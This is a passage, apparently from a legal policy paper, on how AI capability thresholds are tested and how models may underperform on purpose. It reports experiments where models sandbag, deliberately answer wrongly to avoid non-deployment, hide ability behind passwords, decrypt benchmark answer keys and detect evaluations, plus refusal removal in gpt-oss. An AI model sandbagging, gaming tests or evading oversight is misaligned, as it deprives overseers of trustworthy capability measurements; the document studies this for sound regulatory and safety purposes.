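Another Anthropic threshold concerns models that automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

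Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled only if the company gets that gain in one year. Researchers who each do twice as much work may fall well short of this, since they may still have to wait for computers and experiments.

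Anthropic revised the wording of its policy in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, according to the policy's log of changes. The company said it had meant doubling the speed of progress and that the change did not significantly alter the policy.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used this figure to calculate that AI coding tools had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, the result would cross a threshold based on productivity but not necessarily one based on progress.

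In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

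Outsiders have been less persuaded on this threshold than on biology. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. In November, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps three. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, a range that includes a twofold speedup would be hard to reconcile with a confident finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

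METR (2026) ran its own test of Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR worked without pay, which removes one of the problems in the Gujarat audits. But it depended on Anthropic for access and some of its information, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Thresholds and promises that changed

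In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of serious under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps. It also extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

Few companies would volunteer such admissions if prosecutors could use them. The log is therefore a good record of a developer's behaviour without the threat of prison, but a poor guide to how that threat would change it.

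About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The capability threshold stayed the same, but a model that crossed it now needed less protection.

On 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one focuses on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. But it then concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That conclusion seems much closer to the old description than to the new one.

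A developer that changes a threshold as a model gets near it may have an innocent reason, though the timing looks bad. Nobody needs to know exactly what a vague threshold means until then, so that is when developers will naturally find the flaws in their wording. A court would need the emails about the change to tell whether the reason was innocent. California's SB 53 lets developers revise their own thresholds, but a company could not rewrite one set in a criminal statute.

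The largest change was to Anthropic's promises. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers pause, careless ones that continue will set the pace.

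In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to retain promises it would not follow. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks and left the subject to its other policies. It had rated several earlier models "Medium" on persuasion but none of them "High", so the removal did not release it from a duty that already applied.

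### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

Developers and critics can also disagree about what a threshold requires once a model has reached it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. The group said that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

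OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, it had said that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending risky requests to a weaker model. So the dispute was about which safeguards the rating required.

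OpenAI published its explanation in the system card when it released the model, which helps its case because it did not invent its reading after somebody complained. But a developer that can interpret its own unclear rule when it releases a model has a lot of freedom. OpenAI also had to judge the model's autonomy to decide what followed from its first judgement about the model's abilities.

In a criminal case, the ambiguity would probably favour the company. American courts may resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favour, and judges would have even more reason to hesitate if the unclear words came from a company policy. Under SB 53, OpenAI would risk at most a civil fine.

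The case also shows how easily a company can produce conflicting evidence about a model's ability. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, however, OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A prosecutor would show the jury the post, and the defence would respond with the card. The card is more reliable, since Altman was summarising a decision about how to treat the model.

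### Which way developers have erred

Developers announced threshold crossings that they could not prove for Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. These announcements are evidence against the simplest version of the fear about developer sandbagging, which is that developers routinely rig their tests to stay below every threshold.

But developers lost fairly little by being cautious in these cases. Suppose releasing Heron is worth 100 to Larkfield and the required safeguards cost 10. If Larkfield wrongly declares that Heron is over the threshold, it loses 10. If the law bans models over the threshold, the same mistake loses it 100, so its executives would be more reluctant to risk making it.

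Anthropic's record fits this pattern to some extent. It has readily accepted that its models reach the CB-1 threshold, but has so far placed them below CB-2 and the automated research threshold. At those two thresholds, it recommends that the industry have much stronger security, enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. The models may in fact be below both thresholds. The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's judgement on biology, but is more evenly balanced on AI research.

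Developers have sometimes made decisions that are hard to explain if they care only about short-term sales. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly because its abilities had increased so much, and gave only selected partners access for defensive security work. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical even though it was about to release the model.

A developer can also fail to carry out a precaution it has announced. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

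AI companies now write "we cannot rule it out" to explain why they have added safeguards. Under an offence of recklessness, the same words would be an admission that the company knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Larkfield's lawyers would tell staff to avoid the phrase, and perhaps to avoid the tests that might lead to it. To preserve this candour, a legislature could provide that a published doubt is not evidence of recklessness if the company took the required precautions.

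### When a safeguard looks like sandbagging

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, caused a different dispute. Its system card, published when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building advanced language models, and that users would not be told when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quotes the methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals to steer its answers, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

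Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate protections. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and software developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic quickly gave way and apologised, telling WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It revised the system card on 11 June. Anthropic's own apps now send affected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user.

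While the safeguard was hidden, an outside tester who saw Fable 5 do badly on an AI research task could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened it for that request. The low figure of 0.03% gave little reassurance, because a test of AI research could consist almost entirely of requests that the safeguard was designed to detect.

Visible safeguards can distort a score too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

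Suppose the unrestricted Heron can solve 80 of Larkfield's 100 hacking tasks, but the version on sale sends 60 of the tasks to an older model. The older model solves 12 of those 60 and Heron solves 32 of the other 40, for a total of 44. That is below Larkfield's limit of 50, although Heron's own ability is unchanged.

Larkfield has a safeguard if it publicly discloses the switching and also reports the score of 80, but it is sandbagging if it gives a regulator the score of 44 as a measure of what Heron can do. The software and the score are the same in both cases, so a court would have to look at what Larkfield disclosed and which version it tested.

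On that basis, Anthropic's conduct was not developer sandbagging. It disclosed the hidden limits in the system card, though many users would never have read the card. It also reported results for Mythos 5 without the public safeguards, and for some of the biology tests it used an earlier version trained not to refuse harmful requests.

Testing the unrestricted version also matters because employees may be using it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that GovAI researcher Alan Chan argued that published evaluations may not represent how companies use their models internally, where safeguards are sometimes switched off. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude models broke into three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring used on public versions. A law against building or possessing a dangerous model would have to apply to the version inside the company, regardless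 of the filters on the version customers use.

A legislature could make the difference between a safeguard and sandbagging easier to prove by requiring developers to list every mechanism that lowers a model's performance. Official testers would need a way to switch off each mechanism, and the developer would have to log each time one operated during a test. Larkfield could then keep its filters, but leaving a password lock off the list would be an offence in itself, whatever Heron scored.

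## Experiments on testing effort: how far a score rises when testers try harder

A capability score depends on both the model and the effort testers put in. Better tools and more time raised Heron's score from 46 to 83, and real models have gained more than that without any change to the model. Recent experiments show roughly how much each kind of effort adds.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such gains in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of the methods they studied raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training run did. In later measurements, some methods add almost nothing, while changing the software around a model can triple its score.

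### The software around the model

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a harmless test made up of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends partly on how many moves a model needs compared with people. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon's score rose from 49.8% to 97.5%.

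The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the standard software, the model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. The adapted software also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the record of the game when it gets too long.

OpenAI noticed the problem when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3. The standard software of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The model also could no longer see its oldest moves. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced only a sixth as much text.

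ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, told The Decoder for *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that it avoids company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. It now publishes both kinds of score. A reader who sees only one can be misled. The Next Web made this complaint in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* when OpenAI promoted a score of 99.9% for the original GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard software.

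The adapted score is usually the better guide for a criminal law, because an attacker has no reason to choose generic software. OpenAI also uses the two settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so ordinary customers already have them. A developer that tested its model only with generic software could be measuring something weaker than the product it sells.

The choice of software can change which company's model exceeds a limit. With the standard software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, according to Faisal. Fable 5.2 would exceed a limit of 75% on that setup and GPT-6.2 Astra would not, although Astra has a perfect score with its own software.

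The gap could be smaller on a hacking test, because puzzle games depend heavily on memory. But hacking a large network also takes many steps, and a model without a record of what it has already tried will do badly there too.

### Thinking time

Many models have a setting for how long they reason before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of a full test at each setting. Some of these results are below.

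| Thinking setting | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Moving from low to maximum thinking added 45 points with the standard software but less than one point with the adapted software. A tester who used only the adapted software would conclude that longer thinking hardly matters, so testers need to try methods in combination.

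The test with the worst score in the table cost twice as much as the one with the best, so a company that tests badly can't assume that a court will believe it was saving money. But these figures leave out the staff time needed to find a good setup, which may be the larger expense.

Small differences in thinking time can matter when a law compares models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum thinking setting, but only ties with its rivals one setting lower. If Congress banned models more capable than the best one now on sale, someone would have to decide which setting to use for the comparison.

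### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. A company cannot recall such a model, so before the release OpenAI's staff tested how dangerous they could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

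Removing refusals had the largest effect. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. Experts score about 20% on one test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The public version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

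The extra biology training used specialist questions, a web browser, and laboratory procedures with mistakes that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. Scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because gpt-oss had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking exercises helped much less. Its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and found something useful only 4% of the time.

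On the hardest hacking tasks, set in five simulated networks, every model the researchers tried scored zero unless they gave it hints in the prompt. But a hint contains some of its writer's skill, and a novice could not have written these. Under ControlAI's draft bill, a defendant could argue that hints are "meaningful direction" from a person, and that a model that needs them does not have the skill independently.

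More attempts also helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. An attacker looking for flaws in public code could make that many on a private computer, but someone breaking into a live hospital network would probably trigger an alarm long before then, so the right number of attempts in a test depends on the attack. Other uses of extra computing did little. Taking the most popular of many answers to biology questions brought no improvement, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps in a hacking task added at most four percentage points.

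OpenAI used the results to answer two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to the company's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either. On most tests it scored below OpenAI's o3, which was itself below High. The second was whether releasing the model would greatly advance what downloadable models could do in biology. On most tests, a rival downloadable model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

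This was a serious test by a developer with a commercial reason to find nothing. If Larkfield had done the same with Heron, a prosecutor would struggle to call it reckless. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple agent software and fairly little training data. The ARC-AGI-3 results make the simple software look like a bigger weakness than it did in 2025. Many of the model's hacking failures came from mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach, and better software might have prevented some of them. The study shows only what one very capable team could get out of gpt-oss in August 2025, so it can't establish what attackers will get out of it later.

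The researchers also point out a different weakness in the comparison with rival models. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the series can pass the High threshold without any single release looking like a big step.

### When the test itself is too easy

More effort doesn't help if the tasks are too easy or nobody knows how to mark them. Both problems affect the threshold for AI research. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable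 Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer. If a model solves nearly all the original tasks, its score on them gives only a lower bound on its ability.

Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays people to do them for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

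Research also involves judgement, which a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest a real weakness, but it is hard to check whether the models would do better if testers tried harder. A program can mark a thousand attempts at a coding task, each using a different prompt, but an expert would have to read each of a thousand research proposals.

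Developers hold some of the best evidence internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

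Outside testers also need developers to tell them whether a test setup suits the model. Before GPT-5's release, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A legislature could require such answers and punish false ones.

### Three rules for how hard a developer must test

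Suppose a law made it a crime to release a model that can score 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal if it were tested with the standard software and illegal if it were tested with the adapted software, and the law wouldn't specify which result a jury should use. To define the offence fully, a statute has to specify the testing effort as well as the ability and the score.

Legislators could define testing effort by the best known method, the methods a competent tester would use, or the methods a likely misuser could afford. Suppose Larkfield's statute banned models that solve at least 50 of the 100 hacking tasks, and that Heron would have scored as follows on the day of its release.

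| Who tests Heron | Score |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's staff, in four days | 46 |
| A criminal gang with $5,000 | 48 |
| A competent testing team | 57 |
| A hostile state with $2 million | 71 |
| A rival laboratory with the best method known anywhere | 79 |

Under a best-method rule, Heron is clearly over the threshold. This rule protects the public most, and a developer gains nothing by using poor tools. But Larkfield may have no way of knowing what its rival can do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its own most effective training techniques, which other companies can't simply copy. There may not even be a single best method. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes high scores to many design choices that work together. Limiting the rule to published methods would make it fairer, though a small company would still have to try many combinations.

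Heron also exceeds the threshold under a competent-tester rule, with a score of 57. Courts often ask what a reasonable professional would have done, and Larkfield could learn the standard in advance by looking at what other developers do. But the whole industry might test badly, since every developer benefits from a low standard. Competence also depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize's staff are competent testers, but they chose software that gave much lower scores because they wanted a fair comparison.

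If the rule depends on what a misuser could afford, Heron is legal when the assumed misuser is the gang but illegal when it is the state. This rule is the most closely connected to the harm, and the EU's code of practice already takes a similar approach. But the statute or a regulation would have to specify the attacker's budget and skill, or lawyers would argue about those instead.

Testers can also get more from the same budget each year. Frieder ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. This is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard software, though that score comes from a different leaderboard. Developing the system took far more skill than running it does, but according to Faisal, the competition's winning systems are open source, so later users can skip most of the development.

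Some abilities should be tested with the developer's own resources rather than a misuser's budget. If the law is concerned with AI that automates AI research, for example, the most important user is the developer, which has the best tools and the most computing power, so the test should include everything the developer uses in its own work.

A legislature can use different rules for different purposes. For hacking and weapons, the misuser's budget is probably the best way to define illegal models, because it describes the danger the law is meant to prevent. The competent-tester rule is better for deciding whether a developer looked hard enough. Larkfield would then break a testing duty by stopping at a score of 46 when a competent team would have reached 57, even if the only likely attacker was the gang and Heron was legal to sell.

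Whichever rule applies, the law should judge a release by the tools that existed at the time. If Larkfield runs Heron on its own servers, the law can require it to test again when better tools appear and to withdraw the model if necessary. If customers can download Heron, Larkfield cannot undo the release, so the law should require it to leave a margin for improvements that attackers are likely to make.

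## Experiments on models that underperform on purpose, and on catching them

Better tools and more time raise a score only if the model is trying to do well. If Heron fails tasks on purpose, Larkfield's staff could test it for a year and still record 46. Researchers have made models sandbag in many experiments, usually by telling or training them to do badly. In a few experiments, they only gave the model a reason to do badly, and these are a better guide to what an ordinary model might do.

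### Models told or trained to do badly

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, to answer wrongly when a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The models did worse on dangerous subjects but kept most of their performance on harmless ones. The researchers also hid dangerous knowledge in smaller models behind passwords. A model can therefore score badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation while its general performance looks normal.

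Small models don't always underperform when instructed to. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three of them to perform as if they were much weaker. Llama-3-8B's score on psychology questions fell from 58% to 42%, but Qwen-2.5-7B's fell only from 63% to 62%, and Qwen's score on law questions rose slightly.

Training is a more dependable way to make a model underperform. For a detection contest, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to hide some of their ability. Cedar did badly on most kinds of task. Oak did badly only on hacking exercises, where it scored 13 percentage points lower without a password than with one. Researchers like password locks because they can unlock the model afterwards and see what it can really do, which is impossible with a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

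### Models given only a reason

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, came closer to a natural case in December 2024 with an experiment in which nobody told the models to fail. It gave them multiplication problems and a goal, such as advancing human progress through mathematical research. The models also learned that their developers would not deploy a model that got more than half the answers right.

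Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%, and Claude 3 Opus from 35% to 20%. Three other models showed no clear drop. Some of the models that underperformed wrote in their reasoning that they needed to do so. The two Claude models also underperformed when the researchers didn't give them a goal, apparently to remain useful to people.

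A real law could give a model the same motive to underperform as Apollo's researchers did. Models learn from public text, which would include a statute banning models above a capability threshold. A later version of Heron could learn during training that a high hacking score gets a model withdrawn. Larkfield can keep its threshold of 50 tasks out of the test prompts, but the model could still learn about the law from news coverage.

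In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could reduce this kind of behaviour. In one test, OpenAI's o3 read that it might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry, and deliberately got some answers wrong. The researchers then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, of which sandbagging was only one, the share of attempts in which the models acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

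However, the trained models also stated more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is doing real work.

### Making a model believe the test matters

A model with a reason to sandbag may still answer honestly because it does not believe what the testers tell it. *Propensities Please*, the October 2026 study in which models learned that a high score would interfere with a goal, measured how much this disbelief matters in Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave Kimi ordinary data-analysis questions with a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability evaluation, in which a high score would suggest that the model could sabotage research.

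At first Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions. It doubted the note in half of its attempts, and answered honestly in nearly all of those. The researchers then trained it on synthetic documents, which are made-up texts, written as if the evaluation were real and had consequences. After the training, Kimi underperformed on 96% of the questions and hardly ever doubted the note. It never underperformed on the same questions without the note, before or after the training.

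The method could be useful to evaluators because they only need permission to train a copy of the model. They don't have to read its reasoning or build a convincing fake environment. Suppose evaluators did this with Heron and its score dropped from 46 to 20. They would have good evidence that Heron would fail on purpose when it believes a high score will be punished, but they still wouldn't know whether the original 46 was honest. To find out, they could teach a copy that a high score has no consequences and see whether it improves, though the study did not test this on sandbagging.

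If the score didn't drop, the evaluators would have learned little, since the documents might have failed to convince Heron. A drop could also be misleading if the training taught the model to misbehave. The researchers checked for this with a sales scenario in which a model could hide bad terms from a customer. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B that another group had trained to seek rewards. When told that nobody was monitoring it, this model hid the terms in 9% of attempts before training on the synthetic documents and 33% afterwards. The ordinary GPT OSS 120B showed no such effect, so the documents seem mostly to have exposed an existing tendency.

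### The argument over what these experiments prove

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers at the time thought chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimp called Nim and found the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Taylor, think AI researchers may be making similar mistakes. They criticise this research for relying on anecdotes, omitting comparison groups, using contrived stories and describing models as if they had human intentions.

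They object that researchers in the 2024 sandbagging study had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the results are consistent with the idea that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible". Governments would find that much less alarming than a model that deceives them on its own initiative.

Apollo's arithmetic test is harder to dismiss in this way because it compared two conditions, and a fall from 99% to 34% is far too large to be chance. But a model that reads about a 50% limit just before a test may take it as a hint about what the testers want. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that give a model two conflicting goals. If a model were told to suggest one dessert and also told that another was better, nobody would worry if it wavered between them, but the same wavering sounds sinister when the story is about shutting the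 model down.

Later work has answered some of these complaints. *Propensities Please* reports rates instead of selected examples, compares conditions and includes several checks on its method. Cacioli published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. But the objection about instructions is still largely unanswered, because Kimi's motive came from its prompt.

*Propensities Please* first looked for models that would need no such prompt. It put 13 downloadable models in situations where misbehaving could save them from being shut down or restricted. None of the models reliably behaved well just because it suspected oversight. They mostly refused out of honesty, or misbehaved even though they knew it was a test. The search did not cover sandbagging or include the leading American companies' best models.

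None of these experiments caught a deployed model lowering its own score without an instruction, special training or a reason supplied by the researchers, so it remains an open question whether deployed models ever do this unprompted. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a model that did it well would look like a weaker model. Still, if Heron scores 46 when it could score 83, a short test or poor tools are much more likely explanations than unprompted sandbagging.

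### Models that can tell they are in a test

A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research company Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

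A model's awareness that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change how the model behaves. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does, using tools that read a model's internal signals. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice that the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic hardly says whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% is therefore not a rate of deception, since it could include many cases in which the model would have made much the same choice anyway.

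In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how models react to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose of the evaluation wrongly.

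Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the evaluation. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the true purpose of the evaluation and telling it a false one both shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. So a model's guess about what the testers are looking for may affect its results more than its knowledge that it is being tested.

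A quick experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line told the model what the test was for as well as that it was a test. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from only one environment.

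A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of a model's ability to find obscure facts on the web. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them, so its score partly reflected its skill at finding an answer key.

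Evaluation awareness can therefore make a score wrong even when the model isn't sandbagging. Suppose Heron recognises some of Larkfield's 100 tasks and looks up published solutions to eight of them. Its score of 46 would include only 38 tasks that it solved by hacking. Or suppose it realises that the simulated hospital is fake, doesn't try to avoid the alarms, and fails ten tasks it would have completed against a real target.

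A clean result is also harder to interpret if Heron detects that its testers are looking for sandbagging, because its good behaviour in that test is then weak evidence about how it behaves in other tests.

### The UK auditing game

Taylor and colleagues published a paper on their detection contest in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. Only two of the models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models sandbagged without knowing how the red team had trained them, and a referee enforced the rules. The tasks included general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

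To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each honest model. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that the referee could follow. The red team could give the models strange but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, which made the game harder than spotting an altered model.

The blue team had 160 working hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could. The percentages below are the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

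| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about only one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average. In phase one, the team accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In phase two, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple, an honest model, but it also cleared Oak, the sandbagger it had caught in phase one.

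Yew shows how expectations can mislead a tester. It was a copy of a small, honest model that the blue team already had for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to do better, so they became suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. Larkfield's critics could make the same mistake about Heron if they assumed an expensive model must be good at hacking.

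The numbers may overstate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded estimates of 90% or more. The blue team had also done better in an earlier practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. Models with no misleading habits are easier to judge, and a model that sandbags by accident might be easier to catch than one that a skilled team has prepared.

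### What worked and what did not

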